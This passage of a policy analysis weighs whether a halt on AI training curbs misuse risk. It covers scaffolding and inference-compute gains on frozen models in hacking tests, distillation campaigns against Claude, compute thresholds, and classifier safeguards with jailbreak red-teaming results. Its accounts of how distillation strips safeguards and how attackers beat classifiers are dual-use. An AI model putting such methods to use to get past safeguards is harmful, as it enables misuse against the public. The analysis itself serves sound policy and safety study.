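| Putting a few solved examples in the request | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | No | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| LATS, scaffolding that tries and compares several approaches | No | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |
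| Toolformer | Yes | Over 20 on several tests | Unchanged |

A training-only moratorium would allow the first three. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply to particular tests, whereas more training tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being asked, so a model frozen in 2026 already includes much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning.

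The same year, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* that if someone stole a model's parameters and they spread widely, it would be hard to rule out that post-training enhancements would later make the model more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a model that stays in service. He also feared that a ban only on large training runs could lead to extremely fast progress once it ended. He still thought that an American moratorium of this kind, with broad public support, would probably be good, though he had very little confidence in that view.

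Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", which means starting protections at a capability level below the one known to be dangerous. For a moratorium, this would mean judging a model by the capabilities people might draw out of it a year later.

### One model with two sets of software

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on scaffolding, which testers often call a harness. The test has a model play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores it partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with another.

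The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the earlier parts of long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap does not depend on that. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

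OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

These comparisons do not show a frozen model improving over time. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already use both settings, so many customers had the better version from the start. Under a moratorium, a test with plain software can greatly understate the abilities of the models a government leaves in service. The games are a poor guide to harm, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite solution. Better memory would probably help in a long attack on a network, but nobody can estimate the number of break-ins from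 37 points on a puzzle test.

Theory also gives a reason to expect scaffolding to matter in harder tasks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but unable to represent the whole procedure by itself. Software that calls the model repeatedly, stores the results and returns to an earlier step after a failure can make up for this limitation. Attackers already benefit from such software. Guru and colleagues found that it was what distinguished the most dangerous account they studied.

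### More computation and lower prices

The best measurements for hacking come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In its tests, run with the security firm Irregular, models could process up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of this allowance raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the allowance rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt at the full allowance cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

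An attacker can also spend the money on repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts would cost about $200 and have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would probably be lower against a real company, because an early failure might alert the defenders.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave 71 hacking tasks to ten models released over a year. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. By contrast, raising the token allowance from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on a difficult software engineering test, and there was almost no gain on a medical test.

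AISI suggests that computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works. In McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tests, the models were also told when they had solved a task. Someone planning a biological weapon has no such quick check, because checking requires a laboratory experiment. Extra computation is therefore likely to raise the hazard from hacking faster than the hazard from biological weapons.

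AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take an expert. For the strongest models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When AISI described the tasks in an earlier analysis, the longest took 12 hours, and without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length.

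Attackers can already pay for 50 million tokens, so most of that gain is available on the first day of a moratorium. After that, the amount of computation they can afford grows. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues write that advances in AI typically cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year. Part of that fall presumably comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, and a moratorium would stop those.

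Better scaffolding could still lower the cost. Gundlach and colleagues examined results for 18 models on a range of tests and found that changing the scaffolding sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. However, some models did worse after a change, and scaffolding written for one test may not work as well elsewhere. The data compare different scaffolds but don't track them over time, so they can't be used to measure how quickly scaffolding improves.

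### Shared methods and light training

Users can pass on what they learn without sharing a model. In *DIVE* (2026), researchers had a frozen model attempt tasks, get feedback from an automatic checker and write plain-language instructions based on what worked. The model revised these instructions and used them on new tasks, where it did better than with several other methods. It needed no new parameters or help from a stronger model.

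A criminal group could do the same with hacking tasks and sell the resulting instructions. Like finished hacking tools, the instructions would remain usable after the group's accounts were banned. Scaffolding can spread too. Gundlach and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic accidentally leaked the software behind Claude Code.

Light post-training can add more, if the halt's rules allow it. METR (2024) compared agents built on the raw version of GPT-4 with agents built on versions that OpenAI had trained further. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, OpenAI's post-training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added less, and the difference was not statistically significant.

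A deployed model may gain less than 26 points from another round of training, because the comparison began with a raw model and developers have already given deployed models extensive post-training. But the later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better in AISI's simulated attacks, which suggests that developers can still find improvements. Anyone with enough chips can look for similar improvements in an open-weight model.

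### Where the gains may run out

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen parameters limit how far a model can improve by rewriting its own scaffolding. If so, progress would slow as the scaffolding approached that limit. The limit disappears if the scaffolding is also allowed to retrain the model, which is a reason for a moratorium to cover post-training that adds capability.

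Some evidence suggests that leading models are getting closer to such a limit on programming tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40% compared with a basic version. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolding mattered less, the test had become too easy, or developers were slow to update their software.

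Direct comparisons of scaffolding give conflicting results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for those two commercial tools over METR's default scaffolding with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found notable improvements from the same tools over a minimal alternative. The tasks and models differed, so both results could be right.

Gains can also look larger than they are. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), an automated search for better scaffolding greatly improved one model's performance, but that model had initially done worse than a program that always gave the same answer. More computation sometimes does not help. On the information-sorting tasks in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting and did no better.

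*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes closest to following a frozen model over time. It tested one Qwen model under 35 successive releases of the programming tool Qwen Code, with two attempts at each of 50 software repairs. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend, according to the blog post *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026).

With 100 attempts per release, chance could easily move the score by 4 or 5 points, so the study might have missed a slow improvement, though it would probably have detected a steady doubling. The result may still understate what attackers could do during a moratorium, because the tool's developers may have been adapting it to newer models, while attackers would adapt their own tools to the frozen one.

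Defenders can use the same techniques. When AISI had several models search its own cloud systems for weaknesses, all of them found flaws worth fixing, and AISI expects models with larger token allowances to find more. Better scaffolding therefore raises the hazard only to the extent that attackers use it faster than defenders. Some defenders are poorly prepared, however. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity.

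### How fast the hazard could grow

According to AISI's figures, models could complete hacking tasks about seven times as long with 20 times as many tokens. If the relationship is a power law, task length is proportional to computation to the power of 0.65 (ln 7 ÷ ln 20), so doubling the computation lengthens the tasks by roughly 57%.

During the first year of a moratorium, the same amount of money could come to buy more computation in several ways. Belrose's estimate for better chips implies an increase of 32%. In Gan's example, giving customers all the chips freed from capability research would multiply their supply by 2.1, and the table assumes that prices fall in proportion. The last row adds scaffolding that halves the number of tokens needed for a task, though this reduction is an invented figure.

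| Change in the first year | Effective computation for the same money | Length of task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that attackers can use | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Better chips | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Better chips, and freed chips go to customers | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Both, and scaffolding that halves the tokens needed | 5.6 times | 3.1 times |

Harm would probably grow more slowly than task length, since short attacks already work on many victims and an attacker who can easily afford a $10 attempt gains little when the price falls to $5. Defenders would also repair some of the flaws. The hazard from hacking could therefore plausibly do anything from staying flat to doubling in the first year. The worked example's doubling every 24 months, or 41% a year, is near the middle of that range. Growth could slow in the second year because developers can hand over the freed chips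 only once. We have no comparable measurements for biology and fraud, though slower feedback suggests less growth for biology.

The basis for this range is weak. The power law rests on two approximate figures from tasks with no defenders, and the step from task length to harm is a matter of judgement. The study that held a model fixed covered ordinary programming. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* warned that its own attempt to predict such gains contained a lot of guesswork. A new kind of scaffolding, or a moratorium that let developers keep adding skills through post-training, could push growth above the range. Testers could narrow the range by repeating the same hacking tasks on a frozen model every few months, using the best software available each time.

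## Distillation: what rivals took from deployed models and what it gave them

Distillation uses a frozen model's answers to improve a different model, whereas better software and more computation get more out of the frozen model itself. The improved model may belong to a company outside the moratorium and may lack the original's safeguards. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. There is much more evidence of how many questions the developers asked those models than of what their own models gained.

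### How a student model learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The process usually goes as follows:

1. The developer collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as repairing a program.
2. The teacher answers the prompts.
3. The developer discards wrong or badly written answers. For programs and mathematics, software can do much of the checking.
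4. The developer fine-tunes the student, which means training it further on the remaining prompts and answers.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's parameters so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more likely to follow the tokens before it. Training reduces the sum of −ln q over all the tokens, where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to this sum and leads to a small correction, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 and leads to a much larger one.

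Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who popularised the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained their student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the text, which contains less information. A rival can partly make up for the missing information by collecting more examples. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

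The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. If a problem takes ten steps and the student model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The correct final answer reveals that the student made a mistake but not where. A trace gives an example of every step, and if training on traces raised the student's accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve 60% of such problems. Many of the steps would also be useful in other problems.

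In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues measured how much a student model gains from training on a teacher's explanations as well as on the answers. A student with 770 million parameters, trained this way on 80% of the available examples, beat a model with 540 billion parameters on a language test. Without the explanations, the same student struggled to match the larger model even when trained on all the examples. This is why developers try to hide full reasoning traces from their customers, for instance by showing only a summary.

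Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service.

### The campaigns that Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. The distillation campaigns focused on programming, reasoning and tool use.

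Anthropic published much larger numbers in its threat report that September. They cover different lengths of time, so the daily averages in the table are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
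| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime of collecting conversations with Claude through intermediaries, but gave no totals for them.

Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the replies for training. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic counted over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research on model design. The totals therefore measure how much these companies used Claude, and the number of examples their student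 models learned from could be much lower.

Anthropic's count for Alibaba also rose quickly. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports on a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. This is possible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed when it wrote the letter. In that case, the February figures may be too low as well, and the apparent growth in distillation during 2026 is partly due to better detection.

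### Other accusers and the replies

All these numbers depend on Anthropic's own attributions, and the company has an interest in them. In its letter, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories that distil American models and to close loopholes in chip export limits. It was also defending itself against music publishers who accuse it of copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one of their claims exceeds $3 billion. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some of the February cases, with help from industry partners. It has not released the records for outsiders to check.

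Other American companies describe the same practice. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation, according to what OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee. It also reports that Google's threat researchers found similar attempts against Gemini and an increase over the preceding year. Just Security gives no count from either company to compare with Anthropic's.

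The White House also complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies, including StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's counts. The agencies concluded that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models, as quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies also said distillation had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models and cut the cost of research and computation.

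The advisory probably relies partly on the same evidence as the companies' own statements, because the companies have the best records of who used their models. The agencies can also draw on intelligence that the companies lack.

Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, and accused the United States of double standards. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's request for comment, and Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times in June.

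DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published the paper on its R1 model. It said that it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. This statement does not address Anthropic's claims about 2026.

The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard practice begins when it covered the February accusations. The answer matters for a lawsuit or sanctions, but it has little bearing on how much would leak to rivals during a pause, because a student model learns the same things from a transcript whether or not its developer had permission to collect it.

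### What the students gained

Nobody outside the accused companies can compare their models with versions trained without Claude's answers. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Published experiments on other models give some idea of what one model can learn from another's answers.

The early study *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its confident style but not its knowledge. Human raters considered about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, gained little or nothing unless the training examples covered the task closely.

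Two years later, DeepSeek got a much better result with its own models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's reasoning traces. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a demanding mathematics competition, and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with a long course of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, the model solved only 47%. Distillation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that result and R1's.

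Far fewer examples can also be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to about 50%, and to 56.7% when they made it generate more reasoning before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

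The later students were larger and had learned far more mathematics before distillation began. They were also trained on full reasoning traces, and their developers tested them on problems with definite answers. This suggests that distillation works well when it teaches a capable student to use what it already knows, and poorly when the student lacks the knowledge. If so, it should help more with hacking, where much of the skill is choosing and carrying out a sequence of steps, than with areas of biology that depend on obscure facts or laboratory experience.

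The Chinese companies were well placed by this standard. They had strong models of their own, and Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, in two weeks of July, 15 times as many exchanges as there were examples in the R1 experiment. Anthropic says that in its own research it got a significant gain from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But DeepSeek trained its student models on complete reasoning traces from a model it controlled, whereas a rival collecting text from Claude gets a mixture of traces, summaries and bare answers.

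### Dangerous skills and missing safeguards

Anthropic says that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. The September report gives no figures for either claim.

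In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, trained open-weight models on harmless chemistry answers from a safeguarded frontier model. On dangerous chemistry tasks, the trained models closed about 40% of the gap between an ordinary open-weight model and a frontier model without safeguards. A stronger teacher model and more training examples each increased the gain. Harmless chemistry is much closer to dangerous chemistry than office work or web programming is, so the result supports the claim more for neighbouring subjects than for unrelated ones.

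*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated text. A teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Since Qwen, Kimi and Claude have different base models, this mechanism probably doesn't explain a transfer of hacking skill from one company's model to another's.

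The claim about safeguards must be partly true, because classifiers, account checks and monitoring are separate from the model, and a student that imitates the model's text cannot acquire them. A student can learn to refuse, however, if its training examples include refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students picked up some of ChatGPT's restraint and produced less toxic text than before. But a developer that wants useful answers will discard refusals from the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training can also weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse, even when the examples are harmless.

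The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the parameters, anyone can remove those safeguards. The distilled model may then be more useful to a criminal than a slightly better one behind Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards.

One campaign targeted hacking, a skill that attackers want. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu created hacking exercises and tried to have Claude Fable solve them. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and that Zhipu then collected solutions from another American company's leading model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations can use. What rivals can take thus depends on which models are open to the public, and they might be able to take very little during a full halt if Mythos stayed restricted to approved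 users.

### The rivals' own engineering

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, disagrees and says Chinese companies advanced through lawful data and better algorithms (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is no more neutral than Anthropic, since SenseTime is one of the companies Anthropic accuses.

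There is good evidence that DeepSeek, at least, could make progress by itself. It trained a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without giving it examples of reasoning to copy. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek published the method, and other groups have since used similar ones.

Anthropic's own February count also gives reason to doubt that copying alone explains rivals' progress. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples in the R1 experiment and about 1% of MiniMax's total. If distillation from Claude were the main source of progress, MiniMax should have benefited far more than DeepSeek. This argument is limited because 1,000 good examples were enough in *s1*, and DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

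Both explanations are probably partly right. A company needs a strong base model, chips and skilled researchers to make much use of a teacher model's answers, and with those it could have reached the same level alone, though later and at greater expense. The length of that delay is what matters for a pause, and no published experiment has measured it.

### The lag of open-weight models

The lag between the best models overall and the best open-weight models sets an upper limit on how long rivals take to catch up while they can learn from frontier models that are still improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates this lag at about 4 months overall, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about 7 months since 2023. That figure need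 not conflict with the other two, because it compares countries and covers an earlier period on average.

None of these figures measures how much distillation contributed. An open-weight developer could be 4 months behind whether it copied a great deal or nothing. The overall lag is also an average across tests, and developers can train their models to do well on popular ones. The institute's range for hacking is therefore more useful for judging misuse than the overall figure, although its tests are simpler than real attacks.

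If American developers stopped on 1 December 2026 and everyone else continued at the same speed, open-weight models with a lag of 4 to 7 months would reach the frozen level in hacking between April and July 2027. In Gan's example, however, catching up takes twice as long once the leader halts. Doubling the institute's range would give 8 to 14 months, or August 2027 to February 2028.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Distillation could shorten either period, since a country with few experts could start from an open-weight model and train it on the outputs of the best deployed ones.

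### Distillation under a limit on training

Distillation is a form of training, so a moratorium on all training also bans it. Rivals could then distil a deployed model only if they were outside the agreement, broke it in secret, or kept each run below any size threshold the agreement sets. The MIRI draft sets such thresholds, and Anthropic's counts can be used to check how much distillation would fit under them.

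Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are those that the model uses for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion at a time. Suppose that a student of this kind trained once on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, and that each exchange contained 2,000 tokens. That is 302 billion tokens, and the training would take

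6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (302 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² operations.

The 2,000-token figure is an assumption. According to MeriTalk, the American agencies described "billions of tokens across millions of interactions", which suggests thousands of tokens per interaction but is too vague to give an exact number.

The table applies the same assumptions to the other counts. The student models existed before the agreement, so the draft treats all this training as post-training, which needs approval above 10²² operations and is illegal above 10²³.

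| Exchanges used | Operations | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 3.4 million | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| DeepSeek, 12.1 million | 4.6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| All three companies in February, 16 million | 6.1 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| Moonshot, 23 million | 8.8 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| Alibaba, 151 million | 5.8 × 10²² | Needs approval |
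| Alibaba, with two passes over the data | 1.2 × 10²³ | Banned |

The lower limit allows training on about 26 million exchanges of this length. Of the campaigns in the table, only a run as large as Alibaba's would exceed it and need the inspectors' consent. A permitted group of 16 H100s could train on Moonshot's 23 million exchanges in less than a week. The *s1* experiment used the same number of chips for 26 minutes and took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a four-hundredth of the lower limit.

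The result depends on the length of each exchange. If exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for long programming tasks, Moonshot's run would need approval and Alibaba's would be banned. Reinforcement learning can also take much more computation than fine-tuning, because the student model has to attempt each problem many times. The limits would therefore restrict a developer that wanted to move from imitating another model to reinforcement learning.

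A distillation run above the lower limit would be hard to disguise. Under Article IV, the developer must give the coalition's technical body all its training code and data before the run starts. Inspectors could then see that the data consisted of answers from another company's model and refuse consent. Developers don't have to report runs below the limit. Regulators could lower the limit for training on another model's outputs, but that would also affect universities and small companies that use distillation for harmless purposes. Inspectors also have no practical way to watch every small group of chips.

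The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation are all Chinese, so the MIRI draft would bind them. A halt in the United States alone would leave them free to train new models, and the deployed models they allegedly distill from would stay available.

### What a full halt would add

A full halt takes the teacher model out of public use, which stops rivals from collecting new answers but cannot recover the transcripts they already have. Anthropic's figures suggest that by August 2026 Alibaba had enough material for a large training run, and resellers were selling other people's conversations with Claude. Companies that saw a halt coming would also have a reason to collect as much as possible before it began. As with finished hacking tools, withdrawing the model earlier would prevent more of this.

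The worked example assumed that open-weight models leave 0.3 units of harm a month under a full halt. Suppose instead that rivals outside the halt keep publishing better models, which raises this figure steadily to the frozen level of 1. If they take 12 months to reach that level, the full halt's total for the year is 7.8 units. If losing their teacher slows them to 24 months, the total is 5.7. The training-only moratorium totals 12 units in either case, so leakage is 6.3 units with the delay and 4.2 without it. The difference of 2.1 units, a third of the 6.3, comes from leaving the teacher in service.

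Both catch-up times are invented, and a delay of 12 months is probably too long. If the loss of the teacher delayed rivals by only three months, it would account for about 0.8 units. But the example also leaves out the difference in safeguards. If an unprotected open-weight copy is easier to misuse than the original, the moratorium's total would rise above 12 as soon as the copy appeared, and distillation would account for more of the harm.

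Stealing a model's parameters is another way to obtain the same abilities, and Google's threat researchers list parameters among the targets that hackers value most. A thief gets the whole model without a training run, so none of the limits above would apply. A full halt would offer little protection against theft, because the developer would still have the files.

### The limit set by a frozen teacher

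Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers pushes the student towards giving each answer the same probability as the teacher does. Once the two match, further imitation changes nothing. If the teacher is frozen, the student's target stays the same for the whole pause. The students in DeepSeek's experiment came close to their teacher's performance but remained somewhat below it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

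New teacher models are valuable to rivals for the same reason. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A training-only moratorium would end this supply of better teachers, and under Gan's equation followers would then gain less each month. If a follower had no research of its own and each month closed 10.6% of the remaining distance to a frozen leader, a six-month gap would shrink to three months in about half a year and to 1.6 months after a full year, but it would never reach zero.

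A student can exceed its teacher in some respects without new ideas. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of its attempts. If a developer asks ten times and uses software to identify the correct solutions, the developer will have at least one for 89% of the problems (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A student trained on those solutions may then succeed more often than the teacher does in a single attempt. A developer can also combine teachers, as Zhipu did, and get a student that is better overall than any of them. But a developer can't get a solution this way if none of the available models can ever solve the problem.

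In September, according to AP, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a stronger conclusion: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That would be true of a company that only distilled. But a company that had reached the frozen level by imitation, saving money and chips, could go further with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek knew how to improve a model without a teacher by January 2025. In a halt that covered only the United States, the cap on what distillation can achieve would delay a Chinese lead for as long as that further work took. The MIRI draft's limits on training would block most of that work. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's maximum for any new model.

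## Whether safeguards improve while the models stay the same

Rivals have less to gain from a frozen model as they catch up with it, and the model may also be easier to protect. Developers normally have to guard a new model every few weeks. OpenAI, for example, released at least three models rated Critical for cybersecurity between 3 September and 17 November 2026. During a halt, safety staff could study the same models, fix the weaknesses they found and keep the benefit of each fix. The risk of misuse might then fall during the halt even though criminals kept their access.

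AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If so, developers could keep improving safeguards after they stopped improving models.

### Protections for a model already in service

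Developers have several ways to protect an existing model without making it more capable:

| Layer | What it can do for an existing model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block forbidden requests and answers | They also block some harmless work, and attackers find new ways past them |
| Monitoring | Reveals misuse spread over many conversations or accounts | Banned users open new accounts |
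| Identity checks | Keep out banned users and people in unsupported countries | Criminals use stolen keys and false identities |
| Trusted access | Keeps the riskiest functions for approved organisations | Some legitimate defenders have to wait or go without |
| Retirement | Takes a poorly protected model out of service | Customers lose a product, and misusers move to another model |

Monitoring and identity checks work best together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against them all at once. If it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts whose users don't provide it. These measures slow a determined group but may not stop it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the operators quickly moved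 their traffic to a second pool.

### The same model with and without classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to protect a model without retraining it. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Claude uses the list to generate many examples of requests and answers, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them, one to check what the user writes and one to check the model's answer. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, staff can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

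Anthropic tested the classifiers on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The underlying model was the same with and without them, so the improvement came from the classifiers alone. They increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

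Human attackers are a harder test because they can adapt. Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack an earlier prototype, a practice called red-teaming. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the 4.4% figure comes from a later version.

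A public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025 was less reassuring. For five days, none of the 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout, and participants could see how well they were doing from an automatic grader's feedback, which a real attacker would not have. In normal service, Anthropic could also have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

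### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the successor system, which screens traffic in two stages. First, a probe examines the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier checks the request and the answer together.

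*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the system of that name with three earlier designs. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

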